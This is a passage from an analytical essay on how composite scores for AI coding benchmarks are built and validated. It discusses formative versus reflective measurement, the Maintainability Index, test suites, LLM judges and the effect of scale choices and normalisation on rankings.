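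He also objects that the formative equation has no error term for the individual components, so reported income is treated as actual income even though people misremember and round. His deeper objection is that causes must be distinct from their effects. If socioeconomic status consists of education, income and occupation, they are parts of it and can't be its causes.

This distinction rests on a realist view of validity that the psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues set out in 2004. As Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. This is much stricter than the accounts of Cronbach and Meehl, Messick or Kane. A thermometer meets the standard because temperature exists and moves the mercury, but an index whose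 attribute exists only as a combination of its components does not, however well it predicts. Stewart and colleagues applied the standard to an AI safety benchmark and found that no single tendency to refuse harmful requests could account for the results.

Bollen and Bauldry reply that the critics have treated two kinds of component as one. Causal indicators affect an attribute that is distinct from them, as a hospital stay affects how healthy someone feels. They all fit the definition of that attribute, they don't determine it completely, and their weights should stay the same whichever outcome the researcher uses, apart from chance and changes of scale. Composite indicators are only terms in a weighted sum and need not have anything in common. Heise's shifting weights are normal for composite indicators, but for causal indicators they are a sign that something is wrong with the model, perhaps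 that there is no single attribute. In the invented example, the weights of a single coding ability can't be both nine to one and one to four.

This answers the objection about parts and wholes, but only where someone can define the attribute independently of its components. It doesn't remove the problem of measurement error. Edwards recommends measuring each facet separately with several reflective measures and also measuring the overall attribute directly, for instance by asking people how satisfied they are with their job in general. Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007), in *Reconsidering Formative Measurement*, likewise advise researchers to choose reflective measures whenever they can.

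It is unclear whether most researchers accept or reject formative measurement. *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* claims that most authors now reject it, with Bollen and Diamantopoulos among the few exceptions. The paper supports this with a list of ten critical works, which shows that there are many critics but not what most researchers think. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, still treats the debate as open and suggests asking whether the attribute exists in theory beyond the chosen components. If nobody can explain how it does, the score is better described as an index.

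### Composites that claim no hidden attribute

Such an index needs only the formula

c = Σ w_i x_i.

The components and weights define c completely, so there is no ζ. Bollen and Bauldry regard composites of this kind as a convenience. The components need no common theme, and the composite's designers may even fix the weights in advance. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* more critically describes formative models in general as "measurement by fiat". An authority decrees what counts, as an accreditation body does when it lists the conditions a school has to meet. The phrase fits a composite with fixed weights best.

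An index can be sensible even if its weights are simply chosen. A company that cares about working code, speed and readability in the proportions 5, 3 and 2 can rank models accordingly without assuming that coding ability exists. Zhang and colleagues treated their PETSc framework this way when they called its weights the benchmark's policy. On Borsboom's view, validity doesn't apply to such a score, because it isn't meant to measure anything beyond its components. People can still criticise it for serving its purpose badly.

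Authors who define an index don't have to show that its components are highly correlated, but they still have to justify the components and weights. The score can also still be inexact because, as Kruasom points out, the components can contain error even when the composite follows exactly from them. Nor can the authors conclude from a higher composite that a model has more of some general ability that should show up on other tasks. Stewart and colleagues make the same point about safety scores, which can be good enough for an overall ranking but can't establish that one model is safer in a particular respect.

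The right model depends on what a researcher means by a score, not on the score's name. Kruasom shows this with socioeconomic status. A researcher who believes that an underlying social position determines income and education needs a reflective model. One who wants to total a family's resources needs an index. A third might hold that resources create a social position, which then affects how others treat the person, and would need a formative model with outcomes. "Coding ability" could likewise mean a general skill that affects every program a model writes, or a list of things that an employer wants from code.

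### Where coding components fit

AI benchmark developers rarely state whether their components measure one ability or define an index, so readers have to work it out from the data. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, contrasts psychometricians, who tend to assume that a trait causes the responses, with benchmark developers, who pick tasks ad hoc and may define the attribute only vaguely.

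In the COMPASS results from the previous section, correctness and efficiency correlate at 0.655, but quality correlates with them at only 0.089 and 0.022, respectively. The three components have an alpha of 0.51, which rises to 0.79 without quality. An analyst who believed the components measured a single ability would probably drop quality. The remaining score might be a decent measure of how well a model solves algorithmic problems, but it would no longer cover what COMPASS was designed to assess. Kruasom calls this construct drift, in which a series of statistical decisions changes what a score means while its label stays the same.

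Fitting a single ability to all three components fails in a more spectacular way. Since each correlation should be the product of two loadings, the squared loading of correctness has to be

0.655 × 0.089 / 0.022 = 2.65.

A squared loading is the share of a component's variation that the ability explains, so the ability would have to explain 265% of the variation in correctness, which is impossible. The exact figure means little, because it depends on the ratio of two tiny correlations. If efficiency and quality correlated at 0.06 instead of 0.022, the figure would be 97%, just within the possible range. In both cases the ability would explain less than 1% of the variation in quality.

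The 0.655 correlation between correctness and efficiency is weaker evidence of a shared ability than it appears. A program that returns wrong answers presumably fails the large-input tests too, so the two scores partly record the same mistakes. The correlation is also across solutions, while a leaderboard compares models. A hard problem can make every model's solution both wrong and slow. Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad (2026), in *Benchmarking the Titans*, found a similar effect of the task on code complexity. They had four older models solve the same 85 problems in C#, and the complexity of each pair of models' solutions correlated at between 0.63 and 0.69 across problems.

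A correlation across models would be better evidence, but COMPASS covers only three models. They rank in the same order on correctness and efficiency, but in a different order on quality. In the C# study, correctness was almost unrelated to all the other measures, including running time and memory use, with every correlation weaker than 0.18. This is only weak evidence against a shared ability, because just 16 of the 340 solutions failed any test, so correctness hardly varied. Correctness and speed seem partly to reflect one ability, at least on algorithmic problems hard enough to separate the models.

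The evidence on style is better and points the other way. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) ran three static analysis tools on 65,663 Python programs that 73 models wrote for LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition-style problems. Programs that passed the tests had fewer maintainability problems on average than programs that failed. Yet the models that passed more tests generally wrote longer and more complex code, with more style violations per program. Longer programs explain part of this pattern, and several differences shrank or changed direction when the researchers counted problems per line of code. When they repeated the analysis with 29 of the models on HumanEval, an older set of short exercises, the more correct models tended to have fewer violations.

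If style reflected the same ability as correctness, better models should write tidier code on both benchmarks. Extreme cases also suggest that style and correctness are different. In *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026), Stable-Code-Instruct-3B had the best score for code structure but was the worst at producing working programs, which is possible because simple code can still fail the task. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports 1.45 detected issues per passing task for the small model OpenCoder-8B and 2.11 for Claude Sonnet 4, which passed the most tests.

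### Low correlations cannot support both claims

Meaden and colleagues treat the low correlations as validation of their separate dimensions, and then average the three scores. Each step is defensible on its own, but together they don't produce a measure of coding ability. If one ability produces all three scores, a correlation of 0.022 is evidence that one of the scores fails to measure it. If quality is a separate dimension, the low correlation isn't a problem, but the average is then an index that reflects its designers' priorities, not the amount of a single ability.

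Low correlations also don't show that a separate dimension is worth having. A column of random numbers would barely correlate with correctness, and a principal components analysis would still give it its own component. To show that quality is a real attribute, researchers need at least two different measures of it that agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this rule to AI benchmarks. Measures of the same attribute should correlate with each other, and more strongly than with measures of other attributes. COMPASS has only one measure of quality, the CodeScene rating.

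Ghalandarian and colleagues score code quality as an equal-weighted average of five components, one of which is correctness. This overlap is a problem for their conclusion that correctness and quality are "empirically orthogonal", which they base on a correlation of 0.075 between the two. They acknowledge the overlap and plan to repeat the analysis without the correctness component. The overlap also affects their finding that the quality of GPT-4's code falls from 39.5 to 22.4 on the tasks it fails. GPT-4's six failed solutions passed about 49% of their tests on average. If the correctness component is just the share of tests passed, this alone lowers the quality score by about 10 of the 17 points. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the failed code was also badly structured.

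### A decision procedure

Statistics alone can't determine whether the components measure one ability or define an index. Bollen and Bauldry note that no definitive test separates causes of an attribute from its effects, and models with opposite causal claims can fit the same data equally well. Authors should therefore decide which they are claiming before they look at the correlations, and readers can ask the same question afterwards.

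1. Imagine that a model becomes better at coding and nothing else changes. Would every component rise? Then imagine that someone runs an automatic formatter on its output. The style score rises, but has the model become better at coding? If the answers are yes and no, the claim is reflective.
2. For a reflective claim, collect at least four components and calculate their correlations across models, not across solutions. All should be positive once higher means better on every component. If one component doesn't fit, leave it out of the total, report it separately, and give the total a name that matches what remains.
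3. If the components are supposed to bring about something distinct from themselves, such as a patch's value to a project, name it and choose at least two outcomes that it should affect. Estimate the weights for each outcome. If their ratios differ by more than chance would explain, don't treat the result as one attribute.
4. Otherwise, call the number an index or a summary. State whose priorities the weights represent, publish the components beside it, and make no claim about general coding ability. If nobody needs a single ranking, consider publishing only the components, as Huang and colleagues did to avoid subjective weights.

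## Check each component: code metrics, tests and LLM judges

A composite score needs components that measure what they are named for, whether it is a measure of one ability or an index. Giving readability a weight of 20% in an index makes sense only if the readability score reflects how readable the code is. If that score is mostly a count of lines, the index rewards short programs, whether or not they are readable.

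Choosing better weights can't fix this. Suppose test results correlate with the true quality of code at 0.6, while a style score correlates with neither quality nor test results. If both scores have the same spread, a composite with weights w_T and w_S correlates with quality at

0.6 × w_T / √(w_T² + w_S²).

Equal weights give 0.42, and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.58. The best weight for the style score is zero. Random noise like this averages out over many programs, but a component that consistently rewards the wrong property moves the ranking in the same direction every time, so adding tasks doesn't help.

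### The Maintainability Index

One common measure of code quality is itself a composite with fixed coefficients. Oppedijk (2008) gives the formula of the Maintainability Index in *Comparison of the SIG Maintainability Model and the Maintainability Index*, a master's thesis:

171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln LOC.

V is the Halstead volume, G the cyclomatic complexity and LOC the number of lines, each averaged over the functions in a program. A higher value is supposed to mean that the code is easier to maintain.

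Maurice Halstead's volume metric, from 1977, treats code as a sequence of operators, such as + and =, and operands, such as variables and constants. It multiplies the total number of these symbols by the base-2 logarithm of the number of different ones. The line "total = price + tax" has five symbols, all different, so its volume is 5 × log₂ 5, or 11.6. A function with 200 symbols in total and 32 different ones has a volume of 1,000. Halstead never defined exactly what counts as an operator, so tools can compute different volumes for the same code.

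Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of independent paths through the code. The easiest way to calculate it is to count the decision points, such as "if" and "while", and add one. McCabe counted "if A = 0 and B = 1" as a single decision. Most current tools count it as two, and the index uses an extended version that also considers the conditions inside a decision.

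Take a function with V = 1,000, G = 10 and 50 lines. Its index is

171 − 35.9 − 2.3 − 63.4 = 69.4.

With the volume held fixed, halving the lines adds 11.2 points to the index, and halving the complexity adds only about one. In practice, a function with half the lines also has roughly half the volume, which adds another 3.6 points. Raising the complexity from 10 to 60 still leaves the index at 57.9, above the original cut-off of 50 for high maintainability with this formula. But on a standard risk scale that Oppedijk reprints, any function with a complexity above 50 counts as untestable.

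The coefficients come from a regression on engineers' opinions. Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister of the University of Idaho published the index in 1992. *Think Twice Before Using the "Maintainability Index"* (Van Deursen, 2014) describes their procedure. Engineers rated the maintainability of a number of Hewlett-Packard systems from 1 to 100. The systems dated from the late 1980s, were written in C and Pascal, and had 1,000 to 10,000 lines each. Oman and Hagemeister then calculated 40 metrics for each system and looked for the combination that best reproduced the ratings. They and their colleagues built about 50 regression models before choosing one, according to a passage quoted in Bugayenko's lecture slides, *Maintainability Index*.

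Forty metrics is a lot to test on a small data set. Even if none were related to maintainability, about two would correlate with the ratings by chance at the usual 5% significance level.

The index did pass some later checks. Oppedijk lists a study in which an earlier version correlated with human ratings at 0.83, both by value and by rank. Only the correlation by value was statistically significant, which would fit a sample of about six systems. Another study found a rank correlation of 0.81 between measured quality and practitioners' ratings. These correlations are high, but they compare the formula with opinions. The validations that Oppedijk reviews didn't use the time that code changes actually took.

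Later changes to the formula make its coefficients look more like conventions than estimates. *The Software Maintainability Index Revisited* (Welker, 2001) gives the original version, which had 3.42 ln E where the current one has 5.2 ln V. E is Halstead's measure of effort and V is his measure of volume, which replaced effort because some academics trusted it more. The other numbers, 171, 0.23 and 16.2, stayed the same. A new regression would normally change all of them, so somebody probably converted just the one term.

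A variant of the index adds 50 × sin(√(2.4C)) for comments, where C is the share of lines that are comments. Oppedijk found that some authors enter a percentage instead of a proportion. If a tenth of the lines are comments, the correct entry of 0.1 adds 24 points, while an entry of 10 subtracts 49.

In 2007 Microsoft added the version of the index that ignores comments to Visual Studio, rescaled it to run from 0 to 100, and set the threshold for high maintainability at 20. That equals 34 on the original scale, well below the original cut-off of 50, so some code that Visual Studio rates high belongs in the original low band. Microsoft explained, in a statement Bugayenko also quotes, that it wanted to flag code only when it was confident of a problem. That is sensible for warnings in an editor, but it doesn't make the index a measurement of maintainability. Van Deursen complains that tool vendors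 in general copied the coefficients without recalibrating them, even for languages quite unlike C and Pascal.

### How much of it is length

Van Deursen's main objection is that volume and complexity both rise with the number of lines, so a plain line count would work about as well and be easier to understand. According to Oppedijk, Shepperd and Ince reported in 1994 that at least ten studies had confirmed a strong correlation between the size of a unit of code and its cyclomatic complexity. Shape of Code's *Halstead McCabe a complicated formula for LOC* (2025) uses measurements of 730,000 Java methods from 47 projects to work out how volume and complexity depend on length. The relationship isn't linear, but replacing both metrics with values calculated from the line count makes little difference to the index.

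A metric that mostly reflects length can still look valid. Suppose complexity correlates at 0.50 with the time developers need to change a function. Suppose also that complexity correlates with length at 0.90, and length with time at 0.55. The partial correlation, which removes the effect of length, is

(0.50 − 0.90 × 0.55) / √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.55²)) = 0.01.

Complexity then adds almost nothing to what the line count already predicts. These numbers are invented, but the pattern also occurs in recent data. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of ways to improve AI-generated code, cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human- and AI-written functions. Once the researchers controlled for size, complexity metrics carried little information.

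Sjøberg, Anda and Mockus (2012), whose results van Deursen summarises, used the most convincing design. They studied four systems that different companies had independently built as the same application, so differences in size couldn't come from differences in what the programs were for. They concluded that size was underrated as a measure of maintainability and that the sophisticated metrics were overrated. However, four systems is a very small sample, and the result applies more to whole applications than to the short programs in most AI benchmarks.

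Averaging causes a separate problem because most software has a few very complex functions and many trivial ones. If 99 functions have a complexity of 1 and one has a complexity of 100, the average is about 2, so the index barely reflects the function that will cause the trouble.

Defenders of code metrics can point to evidence that some of them predict maintenance costs. In *Software Complexity and Software Maintenance Costs*, Banker, Datar and colleagues (1990) studied maintenance projects at a large site that ran COBOL, a language for business software. Size, modularity and the use of branching all significantly affected costs, and projects on more complex software cost about 35% more than the site's average. This is better evidence than ratings because it measures money actually spent. But size was one of the predictors, and the strength of the relationship may differ at other sites.

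The inventors defended a more modest use of the index than people now make of it. In *Using metrics to evaluate software system maintainability*, Coleman, Ash and colleagues (1994), including Oman, wrote that complexity metrics rarely measure "inherent complexity" but are very good at comparing one part of a system with another. Welker likewise thought the index should direct human reviewers to suspicious code. He compared two programs that print the words of "The Twelve Days of Christmas". The version of the index that ignores comments slightly favoured the first program, as did complexity and line count, while Halstead's effort favoured the second. Welker left it to people who had read both to decide which they would rather maintain, then pointed out that the first has a spelling mistake in its output.

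Newer measures do somewhat better. Cognitive Complexity, which the company SonarSource introduced in 2017, gives extra weight to nested code. Kadam cites a meta-analysis of about 24,000 ratings of 427 code snippets, in which Cognitive Complexity correlated with how long people took to understand the code and how understandable they found it. Results were mixed for whether they understood it correctly. Researchers can also train a model on human labels. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024) describes such models as largely matching the labels, but the set of labelled files is small, so it is unclear how well the models would work on other projects.

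### Code metrics inside AI evaluations

The index has a direct effect on a ranking in Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency*. They had six models write Python code with 170 different libraries and scored 25,500 responses. The total is the plain average of five components:

- functional suitability, which an LLM judge rates by reading the code
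- performance, for which the judge estimates the time and memory the code would need
- maintainability, which is the Maintainability Index
- usability, from a readability model whose inputs include Halstead volume and the number of non-empty lines
- reliability, for which the judge checks things such as the handling of unusual inputs.

None of the five involves running the code. Length also enters at least twice, through maintainability and usability.

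Claude Sonnet 4 came last of the six. Its code usually did what the task asked, but it contained many input checks and a lot of error handling, which lowered its index to 65.32. GPT-4o wrote shorter code with more functional mistakes and got 83.82. Division by five reduces that gap to 3.7 points in the total. The same error handling should raise the reliability component, so it would both raise and lower the composite, with a net effect that depends on how the two scales compare.

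Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.09 between their overall scores and the models' coding ability on other benchmarks. They take this as a sign that existing benchmarks neglect quality. A simpler explanation is that two of the five components depend on length. The other three each correlated moderately with coding ability. With only six models, all these figures are imprecise, since even a rank correlation of 0.83 would not be statistically significant.

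In *A Stochastic Differential Equation Framework for Multi-Objective LLM Interactions*, Shukla and Joshi (2025) score functionality from 0 to 10 by looking for functions, classes, imports, return statements, documentation and error handling, with an adjustment for length. They chose this method to avoid running untrusted code, but the score measures how much structure a program has, and a program with all of these features can still return the wrong answer every time.

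This also affects Shukla and Joshi's main finding, that functionality and efficiency interfere with each other. They base it on a correlation of −0.17 between changes in the two scores over successive revisions. Their efficiency score depends on nesting and control flow, and presumably falls as these increase. If so, a revision that adds error handling can raise functionality and lower efficiency by definition, and at least part of the trade-off may come from the scoring rules. Their functionality score rewards try-catch blocks, which count against a program in the Maintainability Index.

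Kadam reports a more useful test from the MaintainCoder study, which changed the requirements after the code was finished. Multi-agent pipelines had produced code with a high Maintainability Index, but the code became less correct after the change. The index and cyclomatic complexity, both supposed to measure maintainability, moved in opposite directions.

### Weak tests

Running the code is a better check than inspecting its structure, but test results can still be wrong. An incorrect program can pass because no test uses the input that breaks it, and a correct one can fail because a test requires a detail the task never mentioned.

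Suppose the tests accept 10% of wrong solutions and reject 20% of correct ones. A model that solves 60% of tasks correctly then scores 0.8 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 52, and one that solves 50% scores 45. The gap shrinks from ten points to seven, but the ranking is still correct. The ranking can reverse if the tests' error rates differ between models. If the second model has memorised the reference solutions, the tests will reject hardly any of its correct answers, and it will score about 1.0 × 50 + 0.1 × 50 = 55.

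Both kinds of error are common. EvalPlus enlarged the test suite for HumanEval's short exercises 80-fold. Kadam reports that pass rates fell by up to 28.9% and that the models' ranking changed. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects. It had audited tasks that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. The share across all 500 tasks is probably much lower, since faulty tests are one reason models fail a task so often. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could also reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the problem for some tasks, so the memorisation in the example above is realistic.

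Better tests are possible. DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long tasks, uses checks that its developers wrote by hand. An independent judge disagreed with the results of these checks in 1.4% of runs, compared with 32.4% for SWE-bench Pro, which takes its tests from the original projects. Even a perfect test suite would not show whether a maintainer would accept the patch.

Speed and security components need the same scrutiny. In measurements that Kadam cites, running time varied by 12% between identical runs, while the number of processor instructions varied by 0.03%. A component based on a single timed run can therefore give two equally fast programs different scores by chance. The benchmark's inputs may also be too easy to show differences in speed. Le and colleagues re-ran 1,538 tasks from four efficiency benchmarks 30 times each. Only 6.11% of the benchmarks' supposedly fast solutions were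 significantly faster than the ordinary reference solutions.

A security score depends heavily on the choice of scanner. On the same AI-generated code, Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of programs and CodeQL flagged 9.1% to 17%. Neither range is the true share of vulnerable programs, and in a separate test CodeQL found only 27 of 120 vulnerabilities that people had confirmed. A program that does nothing also passes a scan, which is a reason to count a program as secure only if it works.

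### LLM judges

An LLM judge can assess things that tests and metrics can't, such as whether a name makes sense. Researchers often support a judge's scores by showing that they agree with some other score. *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) helps show how much such agreement proves. The AgentRoom system lets several coding agents work in a shared workspace at the same time, and its main test task is a program for keeping financial accounts.

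The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rates coverage of the specification (weight 0.35), signs of correctness (0.30), code quality (0.20) and the rigour of the tests (0.15). A second scorer searches the code for text patterns and weights type declarations and defensive coding at 0.25 each, test quality at 0.20, and design and the share of tests passed at 0.15 each.

Over 246 runs, the two scores correlate at 0.67, so they share about 45% of their variation. Some of that overlap comes from shared inputs, because the judge is also told whether the tests passed. The agents wrote most of those tests. Cho and Lee fairly describe the two scorers as measuring the same thing "loosely, not interchangeably".

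Different judges agree more closely. On subsets of 26 to 30 runs, Sonnet's scores correlate at 0.87 with the smaller Claude Haiku's and at 0.86 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4's. The judges therefore rank the runs similarly, but GPT-5.4 was stricter than Sonnet by 0.151 on a scale from 0 to 1. That gap is larger than the 0.125 by which AgentRoom beat a single agent, so a leaderboard can't mix scores from different judges.

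Agreement between judges is evidence of reliability, but they might all reward code that only looks finished. Cho and Lee tested for this by running the saved programs and checking ten capabilities, such as creating an account and rejecting a transaction that doesn't balance.

| How the agents worked | Judge's mean score | Mean capabilities passed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRoom | 0.669 | 5.06 |
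| Shared workspace and instructions, no coordination tools | 0.588 | 4.70 |
| Shared workspace only | 0.575 | 4.91 |
| One agent alone | 0.544 | 3.67 |
| Separate work, merged afterwards | 0.456 | 1.00 |
| Agents taking turns in a fixed sequence | 0.333 | 1.46 |

Both columns put AgentRoom first and the same two set-ups at the bottom, but they disagree on the order within the two pairs of neighbours. They disagree much more on the size of the gaps. The merged programs all started and then failed every other check, yet the judge gave them more than two thirds of AgentRoom's score. A composite depends on the size of the gaps as well as the order, so the judge's scores would give many points to programs that do almost nothing.

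One likely reason is that the judge received only part of the code. Its input was capped at 4 kilobytes per file and 30 kilobytes in total, while the task requires at least 15 files. A working program might also fail the capability check by responding at different addresses from the ones tested, because the published task description doesn't specify them. Cho and Lee warn against reading their composite as a measure of general software quality, since it leaves out maintainability and security.

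Agreement with developers matters more, but there is little evidence of it for readability. Kadam reports that on CoReEval, a benchmark of readability ratings, LLM scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. The Java scores therefore account for about 6% of the variation in the human ratings. An older statistical model of readability by Scalabrino and colleagues, which takes very little compute, reached 0.31 on the Java code. People also disagree with each other about readability, which limits how high any such correlation can go, but that is unlikely to explain a figure of 0.02.

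Judges' ratings also depend on things that shouldn't matter. When Moon and colleagues made superficial edits to programs, such as renaming variables or adding comments, every judge they tested changed its scores, even when instructed to write tests first. Other studies in Kadam's review found that the order in which a judge sees two programs affects its choice, and that judges favor longer explanations of code while developers prefer shorter ones. In a composite, a judge's bias toward length might partly cancel out the Maintainability Index's penalty for length, so the total would look balanced even though both components were wrong.

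### Testing a component before adding it

A score that once worked can become worthless when developers optimise code for it. Kadam compared several techniques on the same models with equal numbers of calls. Feeding an analyser's warnings back to the model clearly beat generating several programs and picking the best, but only when measured by the analyser's own counts. An LLM judge rated the code produced with this feedback lower on every model. His review also documents programs that got a perfect maintainability score after code had been deleted. He therefore recommends that each quality have at least one measure that no technique has optimised against, and that people review a sample to check the automated scores.

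The sample has to be fairly large. If a judge's scores correlate with developers' ratings at 0.25 on 100 programs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.43, which covers both a useless judge and a moderately good one. With 400 programs, the interval narrows to between 0.16 and 0.34. The programs should be solutions to the same tasks, because otherwise a component can correlate with the ratings just by tracking task difficulty. The component should also predict the developers' ratings better than a line count does.

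A cheaper check, which needs no raters, is to edit working programs in ways whose effect on quality is known in advance. Renaming variables consistently to equally clear names should not change a quality score, breaking the main calculation should lower a functionality score, and deleting necessary input checks should never raise a maintainability score. The Maintainability Index normally fails the last test because deleting the checks shortens the program, which raises its score.

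## Put the components on one scale, then add, multiply or gate

Components that pass these checks still come in different units. Tests give a percentage, a timer gives seconds, and an LLM judge might give a rating from 1 to 5. Any formula that combines them sets how many seconds count as much as one rating point, and this choice can reverse a ranking even when every component is accurate.

### What a change of scale can do to a ranking

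In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified scales by the changes that leave their information intact.

| Scale | Permitted changes | What the numbers show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any that keep the order | which is greater | repairs graded easy, medium or hard |
| Interval | multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | how differences compare | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
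| Ratio | multiply by a positive constant | how amounts compare | running time in seconds or minutes |

Measurement theorists call a conclusion meaningful only if it stays true under every permitted change of scale (Krantz et al., *Foundations of Measurement*, 1971). If one program takes twice as long as another in seconds, it also does in minutes, but a day that is twice as warm as the day before in Celsius (20 and 10 degrees) is not twice as warm in Fahrenheit (68 and 50).

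If a composite multiplies correctness by a quality rating, the ranking can depend on where the rating scale starts. Suppose model A has correctness 0.9 and quality 2, and model B has 0.6 and 4. B wins by 2.4 to 1.8. But a judge's rating is an interval scale at best, since the rubric could just as well have run from 5 to 9 as from 1 to 5. Adding 4 to both ratings gives 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 for A and 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 for B, so A wins even though the code is the same.

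Adding 4 to both ratings doesn't change the ranking by sum, because both totals rise by 4. Changing the unit of the ratings can reverse it. With the original ratings, B wins by 4.6 to 2.9. If the judge's scale were a tenth as wide, the ratings would be 0.2 and 0.4, and A would win by 1.1 to 1.0.

Environmental indices have the same problem with real data. Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* averages two Dutch pollution figures. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The average falls from 258 to 255, so pollution seems to have declined. But with phosphorus in units of 100 tonnes, the average rises from 1,635 to 1,650. (Welsch writes 100 kilograms, but the numbers fit 100 tonnes.) The geometric mean, here the square root of the two figures' product, falls with either unit.

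*Meaningful environmental indices* (Ebert and Welsch, 2004) identifies the formulas whose rankings no permitted change can reverse. The table follows the summary in Welsch's later chapter, which assumes that the index has no sudden jumps, never falls when a component improves, and meets some technical conditions.

| Components | Safe formula |
|---|---|
| Interval scales with separate units and zeros | only a ranking by one component |
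| Interval scales with a shared unit but separate zeros | weighted sum |
| Ratio scales with separate units | weighted geometric mean |
| Ratio scales with a shared unit | a family that includes both of these means |
| An interval scale and a ratio scale | only a ranking by one component |

Most coding composites belong in the last row, because they combine ratings with quantities such as running time. Any formula that uses both gives a ranking that depends on someone's choice of scale.

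One way to put the components on one scale is to convert them to a common unit from outside the index. Nitrogen and phosphorus both feed algae, and a kiloton of phosphorus does about as much harm as ten kilotons of nitrogen, so environmental scientists can convert both to phosphorus equivalents and add them. For code, the unit might be a developer's time. If a failed patch takes up two hours of a team's time and each style fault takes up five minutes, the team can add the minutes.

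The other option is to accept the choice of scale as part of the index. For example, a company can decide that one rating point is worth ten percentage points of tests passed, and then keep that scale fixed. This is reasonable for an index of stated priorities but not for a measure of coding ability, because a ranking of ability should depend on the models rather than on how somebody numbered a rubric.

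### Repair levels and Elo ratings

Bantel, Strack and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Performance*, tested how well three models write parallel programs, which split work across many processor cores. Their composite, the Parallel Code Generation Quality Score (PCGQS), is

PCGQS = ½ C + ½ S.

C depends on how much repair the program needs: 1 for none, 0.75 for an easy fix, 0.5 for a medium one, 0.25 for a hard one, and 0 if nobody can feasibly fix it. S measures how well the program uses extra cores and is the average of two terms:

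S_strong = average of T₁ / (p × T_p) and S_weak = average of T₁ / T_p.

T₁ is the running time on one core, T_p is the time on p cores, and the averages cover the core counts tested, up to 128. In the first term, the problem stays the same size, so a perfect program on four cores takes a quarter of the time and scores 1. In the second, the problem grows with the number of cores, so a perfect program's running time stays constant.

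The repair levels are ordinal. A hard fix is more work than a medium one, but the definitions don't make the steps equal. Suppose one program runs without repair and has S = 0.5, while another needs an easy fix, such as adding a missing header line, and has S = 0.7. The first scores 0.75 and the second 0.725. If an easy fix were worth 0.9 instead of 0.75, the second would score 0.80 and rank first. The order changes once an easy fix is worth more than 0.8.

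With ordinal data, if one model has the larger share of programs that need no repair, the larger share that need at most an easy fix, and so on down the levels, it has the higher average C whatever values the levels get. Gemini 3 produced more programs that ran without repair than the open model Qwen3-Coder. But when Bantel and colleagues allowed repairs up to the medium level, Qwen overtook it on two of the four problems, with 100% working programs. When the model with the larger share changes from one level to another like this, the values assigned to the levels can determine which model has the higher average.

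The overall scores were 0.7425 for ChatGPT-5, 0.7008 for Gemini and 0.5702 for Qwen. ChatGPT-5's lead is probably reliable, since it produced the most correct code and scaled about as well as Gemini, but the sizes of the gaps between the scores are less meaningful.

S has a more solid scale, with a natural zero and no units, but it has other weaknesses. Bantel and colleagues measured scaling after fixing the programs, so part of the credit for a repaired program's S belongs to the person who fixed it. A program that needs a hard fix and then scales perfectly gets 0.625, more than the 0.60 of a program that works at once but has S = 0.2. Both terms also compare a program with its own time on one core, so a program that is ten times slower at every core count gets the same S.

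Elo ratings raise a different question. In a standard Elo system, a model rated d points above another should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their comparisons. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 200 points to every rating changes no prediction and the zero is arbitrary. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* fixes it for the business-project benchmark AA-Briefcase by setting GPT-5.5, at medium effort, to 1,000. On another of the company's benchmarks a different model is fixed at 1,600.

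The conversion for the Intelligence Index is

clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000),

where "clamp" keeps the result between 0 and 1. Without the clamp, moving the anchor would add the same amount to every model's index. With it, a model rated 400 and one rated 300 both get 0, but they would differ if the anchor were 200 points higher. This is unlikely to matter at present. A model has to be 500 points below GPT-5.5 to reach the floor, which means winning about 5% of comparisons with it.

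The divisor matters more. AA-Briefcase and the coding benchmark FrontierCode each have a weight of 15%, so a gain of 20 Elo points, equivalent to winning 53% of comparisons instead of 50%, counts as much as one more percentage point of code changes on FrontierCode. This conversion rate doesn't follow from either scale, and Artificial Analysis reserves the right to change it as models improve. When the company changed how it fits the ratings in version 1.1 of AA-Briefcase, the ratings shifted but their order largely stayed the same. A weighted sum depends on the distances between ratings, so such shifts can change it even when the order on the AA-Briefcase leaderboard stays the same.

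### Three ways to normalise

Most designers deal with different units by converting each component to a common range. Min–max normalisation sets the worst observed value to 0 and the best to 1:

(x − min) / (max − min).

A z-score is the number of standard deviations from the average:

(x − mean) / standard deviation.

Reference-based normalisation compares each value with a fixed standard from outside the data, such as a legal limit or an expert's solution.

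The choice between them can change which model ranks first. The table applies the first two to the average scores in COMPASS, whose composite is the plain average of correctness, efficiency and quality. The first column averages the scores on their original scales, which go up to 100.

| Model | Original scales | Min–max | z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 92.6 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.8 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
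| Claude Opus 4 | 66.6 | 0.26 | −0.80 |

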